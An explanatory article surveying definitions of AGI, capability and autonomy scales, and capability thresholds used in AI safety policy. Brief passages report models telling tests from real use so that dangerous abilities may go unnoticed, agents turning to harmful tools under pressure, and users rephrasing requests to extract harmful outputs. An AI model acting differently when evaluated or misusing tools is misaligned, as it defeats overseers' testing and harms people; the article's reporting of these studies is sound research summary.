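# AI capability thresholds between narrow tools and AGI, and why safety practice treats systems below human level differently

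## What do narrow AI, AGI and human-level mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they do a task and in how many kinds of task they can do. Narrow AI means a system that can do only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Examples include programs that play chess or predict the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which require thinking rather than physical action. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best people at nearly all of those tasks. Most of the systems that companies and governments argue about today fall between narrow AI and AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes leading systems that pass licensing exams in law and medicine but still fail at some basic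 tasks.

Developers and lawmakers attach safety measures to thresholds between narrow AI and AGI. A few of these thresholds depend on how closely a system matches people's general ability, but many more depend on one dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The two kinds of ability are easy to confuse, partly because people use "human-level" for both.

### Performance and generality

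Three examples help distinguish the main ideas. Stockfish is a chess program that no human player can beat, but it can do nothing else. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and in the process becomes able to write, translate, code and answer questions. With a web browser and a code editor, it can work as an agent, carrying out a job over many steps. Its abilities are broad but uneven. The third example is a hypothetical machine that matches a person at everything cognitive, including learning a trade that is new to it.

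*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines performance as how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Stockfish, a chess engine, has the highest possible performance but almost no generality. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) gives the opposite example of the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

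Morris and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels of performance. Their examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
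| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level sets the minimum for its performance on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most of them and may do far better on some. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were already Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Emerging overall. That single rating hides the mix of strong and weak abilities, which researchers call a jagged profile. The *International AI Safety Report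 2026* says leading systems match or exceed experts on tests of graduate-level science but still describes them as "jagged".

The table's split into narrow and general is also rather coarse. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide generality into five grades. As the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, their grades depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are, whereas Morris and colleagues look at the minimum performance across tasks. A graded scale better suits a language-model agent that is excellent at software, decent at research and poor at unfamiliar screen layouts.

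"Human-level" means performance equal to that of a particular group of people, on particular tasks, under particular conditions, and the term means very little unless all three are stated. Most adults barely play chess, so a program that beats the median adult may still lose to a keen amateur. Morris and colleagues (2023) therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill so, for example, they would measure English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model that answers virology questions slightly worse than a typical virologist would be below human level by the 2023 standard and far above it by the 2026 one.

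### Tools and agents

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving its steps. A system's autonomy doesn't follow from its ability. A car that could drive itself anywhere would need no driver, but Morris and colleagues would still class it as narrow AI. The hypothetical system that matches people at every cognitive task could be used only to answer questions for someone who decides what to do with the answers.

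*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates this with an agent that keeps the same model, software and task, which is to report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The user's role varies between operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the user is an operator, they plan the work and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a document on request. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans the work, does the reading and periodically asks for guidance, and the user may have no direct way to take over. The agent is equally capable in both cases, so "tool" and "agent" partly describe the arrangement between a system and the people around it.

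It is less clear how freely developers can choose a system's autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Morris and colleagues see the two as less independent. In their scheme, greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous uses without forcing anyone to adopt them, and a fully autonomous assistant probably requires Exceptional AGI. These positions are compatible if capability roughly limits how much work people can usefully hand over, and people then choose how much to hand over within that limit.

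Different people can choose different points, which complicates safety. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model may look very different depending on its environment and the software that others build onto it. For example, a system that recommends trades can make them itself once somebody connects it to a market. They also point out that greater autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight, and they do not consider full autonomy desirable unless developers have contained the system's effects, limited its capabilities and aligned them robustly with what people want.

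### Capability and propensity

Describing a system by its ability and autonomy leaves out its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as capable of a task if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable circumstances. The paper gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refuses, and so has the capability without the propensity.

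"Tried" is an odd word for a program, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) keeps it in quotation marks. Because the definition depends on what a model would do if it "tried", a failed test is much harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not have shown it because the instructions were poor or its training steered it away from the task.

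Some evidence suggests that propensities vary independently of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities did predictably better or worse at tasks depending on these tendencies. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured whether models working as agents would turn to harmful tools under pressure, and found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety. That result covers one set of models, and later training methods might change it. For now, nobody can infer that a model will behave well from a high capability score or that it is harmless from a polite refusal.

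### Where the term AGI came from

The term AGI is older than most of these distinctions, and its early users did not always make them. Gubrud (1997) used "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that once machines could replace human brains in factories and command posts, a state could build and use weapons without being slowed by tired or reluctant people. The paper defines advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues omit "industrial or military" when they quote this definition, which hides its military origin.

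Gubrud did not think such systems had to be conscious or resemble a brain. He expected real ones to take surprising forms and bypass human equivalence. His 1997 text anticipated the jagged profile fairly well.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by Ben Goertzel, dates this to "2002 or so" (Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, give 2001), when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed an unfair description of a chess program like Deep Blue. It also had a separate meaning in philosophy, about whether a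 machine really has a mind. Goertzel did not love the new phrase, and still thinks "general" is a problem because no real intelligence is good at everything.

Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", which then made up the vast bulk of the field. Under its definition, an AGI must have broad abilities and also control itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A machine that answered every question as well as the best human expert, but did nothing unless asked, would not qualify.

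Later definitions of AGI mostly don't require an inner life, but they still require broad ability. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 explainer from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system at least as able as people at almost every cognitive task. Definitions still differ. The one in OpenAI's charter, for example, still requires "highly autonomous systems".

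### From test scores to safety thresholds

To place a real system on these scales, testers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If people have taken the same test under the same conditions, their results serve as a human baseline. A benchmark loses its value once the answers are in a model's training data, so Burnell and colleagues want test questions to stay private.

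The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. A model that fails an accounting task on its own may pass it with a spreadsheet and a second attempt. Burnell and colleagues concede that crediting the model with the difference is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose its parts and people will use it with its tools. A published score therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a better harness can raise the score without any change to the model.

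A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as blocking harmful requests, monitoring use, restricting access, or protecting the files that contain the model from theft. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger safeguards.

Such a threshold is usually defined by a specific dangerous ability rather than general intelligence, so a system can cross one while remaining worse than people at much else. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model from Meta, gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test for human experts and two models, neither of which is considered an AGI. The experts scored 22.0%, the coding model scored 23.8%, which is a tie given the margin of error, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored 40.7%. These results show that systems without general human-level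 ability can perform at expert level on a test in a sensitive field. They don't prove that a model has crossed any threshold, because answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one.

It makes sense to define thresholds by capability even when a model reliably refuses to use that capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A person with bad intentions can also supply the intent, physical labor and laboratory that the model lacks. Morris and colleagues expect risks below the Expert AGI level to come more from what people do with AI than from AI acting against them. Some thresholds are more closely tied to general ability. Automating AI research, for example, draws on many skills at once, so a system that reached that threshold would probably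 be strong at many other tasks.

The question of what counts as AGI became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model Astra and announced that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Researchers disagree on the answer. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less data than today's models do. A safety rule that took effect "at AGI" would have been in force for years by Agüera y Arcas's definition but would not yet apply by Bach's. Developers have had to act without an agreed definition. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish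 tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed until after release.

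## Why do researchers define AGI differently?

Shane Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a field of study and did not define it. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, treating it as a thing rather than a field, so the term needed a definition. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says that leaving it undefined was perhaps a mistake.

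Others have since defined AGI for their own purposes. OpenAI needed a definition for its mission statement, and a team at Google DeepMind wanted a common language for comparing models. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a target that would steer research. Legg himself wants to mark the point where machines start to belong in roughly the same category of intelligence as people.

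Suppose a program drafts contracts, keeps accounts and writes software better than most professionals, and works for weeks without supervision. But it can't learn lasting new skills on the job, and it plays a newly invented card game very badly even after someone explains the rules. This program might well be an AGI by OpenAI's definition, but it isn't one by Legg's.

### Outperforming people at paid work

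OpenAI's 2018 charter uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must therefore do better than people, not just match them, and must do the work itself rather than advise someone who does it. It can still fail at many tasks if nobody pays much for them. The imaginary office program would qualify, regardless of how well it played cards, if contracts, accounts, software and similar work made up most of the work people pay for.

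The charter contains no argument for this wording, but the wording suits the company's stated aims of spreading the benefits of AGI and preventing a concentration of power. Both aims depend heavily on who, or what, does the world's paid work. Morris and colleagues, the DeepMind team, see merit in the definition because it concerns what a system can do rather than how it works, and because people can at least try to measure economic value.

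The definition of AGI also affects when OpenAI would have to act on one of its promises. Its charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A rival might be ten years from building a system that outperforms people at most paid work, but only one year from meeting a less demanding definition.

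Nobody has settled how to measure "most economically valuable work". Counting occupations, hours or wages could give three different answers. The phrase may or may not cover physical work, although Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include it. Prices also change. If a machine translates for almost nothing, people stop paying much for translation, which then makes up a smaller share of valuable work. A system might therefore take over one trade after another and still not do "most" of what people pay for.

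Morris and colleagues also object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. They add that if a system has to produce economic value to count as AGI, laws or public resistance could keep a fully capable system from ever qualifying.

Some definitions go further and use only economic results. METR lists two: $100 billion in profits, which the news site TechCrunch reported as a definition used by Microsoft and OpenAI, and 10% world economic growth, which Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella proposed. These are easier to check than the charter's wording but are worse tests of generality. A company could earn $100 billion from a collection of narrow tools, and a very general system would earn nothing if its owner kept it in a laboratory. METR itself reserves "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even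 on complex projects that last months, whether or not anyone makes money from it.

OpenAI hasn't stuck to one wording either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or the economy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission without defining AGI, and writes that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", which is closer to describing a scale than a single threshold.

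### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues had proposed such a scale in 2023. They start from the common idea of a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks" and divide the ground on either side of it. Before doing so they went through nine existing formulations of AGI or something like it, and drew six principles from what they liked and disliked:

- What a system can do matters, and how it does it does not. An AGI need not be conscious or work like a brain.
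- Breadth and performance both count. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues reply that a model also has to be reliably correct.
- The tasks are cognitive rather than physical. They include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
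- Potential is enough. A system that could do a job counts even if no employer uses it.
- Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even when a multiple-choice exam would be easier to mark.
- AGI is a path with stages, and each stage needs its own tests and its own list of risks. The model here is the set of numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

The result is the scale of five performance levels already described, on which the general models of 2023 were all at Emerging, the lowest. Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions of AGI on this scale. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging, an early formulation of Legg's at Competent, and the OpenAI charter's at Exceptional. So two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about what a system can do but have different levels in mind.

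A system's level can also be lower in practice than in principle. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, though its trouble with hands and lettering kept it from being rated Exceptional. In practice it may have been only Competent, since most people did not know how to write the instructions that produced its best images.

Autonomy has its own scale. Its last column gives the level of AI that Morris and colleagues think would probably make each arrangement workable.

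| Autonomy level | Arrangement | Example | AI probably needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Typing in a text editor | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and hands over dull parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
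| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training at chess with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and a person guides it or does smaller parts | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI acts fully on its own | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

DeepMind's scale separates capability from autonomy, and people may prefer less autonomy than the technology allows. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving instructor will want one that doesn't. The OpenAI charter, by contrast, includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI. A machine that matched people at every cognitive task but only answered questions could therefore be an AGI on DeepMind's scale but not under OpenAI's definition.

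The scheme is weakest on breadth. Each level sets a standard for "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up the full set or what share is enough. They suspect the share is very high but probably below 100%, because individual people aren't good at everything either. They also leave open whether any tasks are compulsory, though they call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality. Without a rule about compulsory tasks, it is unclear where the office program belongs, since it might be Expert at hundreds of tasks but can't learn a card game.

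Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark, because they consider building one too complex and think it needs people from many organisations and disciplines, but they do describe how one would work. A tester could show fairly simply that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that a system qualifies would take a large collection of tasks that testers keep adding to. Three years later, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, still saw "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI and proposed their own.

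### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines the intelligence of a system as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and adds that any measurement has to account for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with. Experience is the practice or data it receives. Generalization difficulty is, roughly, how far the new situations differ from those it has already met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

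Chollet's formal definition of intelligence separates the learner from the programs it produces. During training, a task presents a situation, such as a position in a game. The learner writes a "skill program", which responds to the situation, and the task returns a score and feedback. The learner then updates itself and writes a new program. After training, the last program responds to new situations without the learner's help. Chollet attributes skill to this program and intelligence to the learner, which is more intelligent the less knowledge and practice it needed to produce a good program.

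This separation is needed because developers can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalize. They can build in knowledge, as the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or supply large amounts of data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores an enormous number of game situations with a good move for each, and handles any new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but its ability to generalize would remain tiny.

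Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chess misled people about machine intelligence for so long because nobody is born knowing how to play. A person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn the game, and could probably have learned many other things instead. The same inference fails for a machine built to play chess.

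The paper defines intelligence in general, and takes "general" AI to mean AI about as general as human intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of benchmarks derived from Chollet's work, has turned this into a definition of AGI, which it words in several ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". *ARC-AGI Series* requires only that a system "match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize (2025) considers AGI achieved once nobody can find a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. These definitions can conflict. A system that learned most things as fast as people do, but could not learn a few skills at all, would arguably meet the second definition and fail the other two.

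In *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize calls the automation of most economically valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because skill at known tasks may reflect knowledge supplied in advance. By this standard, the office program is an impressive product but not an AGI, because it can't learn.

In practice, however, priors and experience are very hard to measure. A large language model has taken in far more text than any person could read, and outsiders rarely know exactly what that text included. When the model solves a seemingly new puzzle, it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from its training. Chollet therefore uses puzzles that rely only on knowledge people have from birth or soon after: object persistence, goal-directed action, small numbers, and basic geometry. The newest ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, also counts the moves a player needs in an unfamiliar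 game, but this measures only experience within the game, not experience from training.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now beaten the human baseline on that count, but ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. That seems right, but it leaves the foundation with a definition of AGI and no test that would show a system meets it.

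Learning efficiency is also a poor guide to what a system could do to the world. A slow learner with vast knowledge might still take over most office jobs. If it knew how to make a dangerous virus, it would be a threat even if it had needed a million times more reading than a virologist to learn how.

### Doing what people can typically do

Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues in the Google DeepMind interview that a lower standard would include systems that still fail at things we expect of people, and that a much higher one would exclude many people, although we believe that people have general intelligence.

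Legg's minimal AGI needs to perform only as well as people typically do, but across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. He would first test a system on perhaps thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known. A system that failed any of them would not be a minimal AGI. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two, or longer, searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team could look inside the system during the search. A single such task would disqualify the system, but if the team found none after months of searching, Legg would accept it as a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

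A system can be far better than people at some tasks and still fail this test because it is weak at others. One that proved famous theorems but couldn't learn a made-up card game would not qualify. In December 2025 Legg thought that AI was already far better than people at languages and general knowledge, but that it was poor at learning over long periods, as people do in a new job. He also thought it struggled with some simple visual reasoning, such as counting the lines that meet at one point in a diagram, or working out that a car looks small because it is far away. These examples are a year old and may be out of date.

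For the same reason, Legg objects to tests of a single achievement. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Legg replies that a trading algorithm might pass this test without being able to do anything else.

Legg places full AGI above minimal AGI. Full AGI covers everything that human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Superintelligence lies beyond that, and he admits that every definition of it he has tried has had serious problems.

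The definition of minimal AGI depends mostly on the word "typically", which can lower the bar considerably. Most people can't draft a sound contract or diagnose a rare disease, so a minimal AGI wouldn't have to either. Morris and colleagues, again including Legg, match his earlier formulation to their Competent level, but the match is loose because a Competent system would have to draft contracts as well as the median person who has that skill.

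Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, thinks Legg has lowered the standard for AGI. *No Virginia AGI is not imminent* quotes a social media post in which Legg defines AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus objects that this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from how the two had previously discussed the term. Marcus's own standard is higher. The five tasks he has proposed as tests include cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program with no bugs, and very few people could do the second. Legg's definition in the post is also looser than his two-stage test, because "virtually all" allows a few failures and the test allows none.

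### Is "human-level" a definite property?

All of these definitions compare machines with people in some way. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that this comparison is not well defined, because people differ in ability, culture, education and tools, and nobody has fixed the list of tasks or the time and resources allowed for them. Even an agreed human baseline wouldn't capture generality, because people are good mainly at what their surroundings have prepared them for. They fail, for example, at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for any computer. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

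The paper's alternative is to make every hidden choice explicit. Anyone who claims that a system *A* is an AGI has to name a family of tasks, a distribution μ that gives how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget *B* that limits such things as computing power, time and tools. The system's generality is then its expected performance on a task τ drawn from that distribution:

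$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)]$$

The same system can pass or fail a test depending on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on written questions and 0.30 on visual puzzles, and the pass mark is 0.80. If nine in ten tasks are written and the rest are visual, its expected score is 0.885 and it passes. If half are visual, its expected score is 0.625 and it fails.

Majumdar also proves two stronger results. One is that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, because there may be "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which its performance suddenly collapses. How much this matters depends on what counts as a tiny change. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a tester replaces 1% of the tasks, the average can't move by more than 0.01, so only a system within 0.01 of the pass mark could lose its status. But if the tester rewords every task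 slightly, a brittle system could fail all of them. This practical worry is a reason to test systems on variations of the same question.

The other result is that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Similar limits apply to almost any interesting question about what computer programs do, but engineers still learn a great deal from testing programs, so the result does not make tests for AGI useless.

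Chollet had accepted much of the underlying point in 2019. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on the surface of Venus, and human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding short routes between points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet therefore rejects universal intelligence as a goal. Unlike Majumdar, though, he argues that measuring AI against people is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", because researchers can sensibly assess only human tasks for now.

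Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that a vague boundary can still mark a real difference. He compared reaching AGI to driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area. The Bay Area has no exact edge, so two passengers could argue for half an hour about whether they had entered it. But they would clearly be outside it in Los Angeles and inside it in the middle of San Francisco.

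This is a good answer to the claim that "AGI" means nothing. It's less help for writing a rule, because a rule also has to settle the cases near the edge, and for that Majumdar's demand for named tasks, measures and budgets is hard to avoid. The comparison also assumes a single measure of progress. A jagged system can be in central San Francisco for mathematics but still near Los Angeles for learning on the job, so there is no single answer to whether it has arrived.

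### How definitions change forecasts

Legg's own predictions show that one person's date for "AGI" can shift by years depending on the definition, even when their view of the technology stays the same. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported after the podcast that he expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that. Legg says that people whose timelines differ from his often turn out to be using another definition, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

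Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI differently. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, something almost no human could do. His forecast of two to three years seems to concern something much nearer to full AGI than Legg's does, which makes it the bolder of the two, even though the timelines may sound similar.

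Two forecasts from November 2026 look even further apart. Digg reported that Legg now gave minimal AGI before 2028 a provisional chance of 65%. In the same week Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave 2040 as the median forecast of Ege Erdil, another Google DeepMind researcher, for "full automation". Someone could hold both views without contradiction, because full automation is presumably a far higher bar. A machine could do the thinking that people typically do long before machines had taken over all the work, especially if that includes physical work such as plumbing or nursing. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the online games store Steam, and robots that do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed.

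Wording can change forecasts even when one group of people answers similar questions. In a 2023 survey, the group AI Impacts asked AI researchers one question about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another about when they could do so for every occupation. The median date for occupations was decades later, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A gap that large suggests that many of the forecasts were not firm beliefs about a date, and that a survey's headline year depends heavily on which question the reporter picks.

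Definitions don't explain every disagreement. In the discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, estimated the probability of the same event, a rapid acceleration that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They differ over whether AI that improves AI research can keep speeding itself up with a fixed supply of computing power, which a shared definition of AGI would not settle.

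## How can an AI system be compared with a person?

Finding out whether a system meets a definition of AGI takes five steps. A tester chooses a set of abilities, builds tests for each one, gives the tests to people, ranks the system against their results, and decides whether to combine the results into one figure. For memory, the tester might read a grocery list to 500 adults and ask them to recall it the next day. If the system recalls more items than 300 of the adults, it is at the 60th percentile on that task. The tester then has to decide how much that result should count relative to the results for reading, planning and other abilities.

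Two recent schemes, one led by the Center for AI Safety and the other from Google DeepMind, make different choices at nearly every step.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together, because those tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests follow it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes, however, that AI researchers have mostly argued about general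 intelligence without referring to this research.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in a standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch and movement to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They group the rest into ten domains worth ten points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
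|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
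| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the color of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
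| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 got two of the four induction points and none for adaptation. The adaptation test is the card-sorting task in the table, in which the tester tells the player only whether each move was right.

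Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. GPT-5 could handle a long document within a conversation, which GPT-4 struggled to do, but neither model remembered anything after the conversation ended. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott call long-term memory storage the most uncertain of the remaining gaps, and the only one that needs a research breakthrough rather than ordinary engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since written that newer models make him more confident in that forecast.

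The two totals date from October 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed no others in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 with the software to work as an agent would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he strongly doubts that it would reach 100% in every domain.

GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't mean that it was 57% as intelligent as a person. Each domain contributes at most ten points, so a model gets no extra credit for knowing far more than any human. The total also depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would have scored 74 if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40% equally. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

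Their scheme describes tasks but doesn't specify tests, so graders can use the best ones available at the time. This should keep the scheme useful for longer, but two careful graders can reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism. CHC theory fixes the list of domains, so an AI researcher can't change it to suit a favourite model, but the researcher still decides how to adapt the human tests, what kinds of memory to allow and how to add up the results.

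### A profile of percentiles

DeepMind's framework, from March 2026, draws more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it for every faculty.

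Testers should use several tasks in different formats for each faculty, because an unusual format can itself raise or lower a score. Some tasks should be easy for people and others test their limits. The questions stay private, and an independent body checks the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools as the system. For each faculty, the testers calculate the share of these people that the system beats.

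The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. A system might be at the 90th percentile for reasoning and the 5th for learning. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median on any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations, and a system above the median on all ten to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, although even a good sample would miss some of what people can do.

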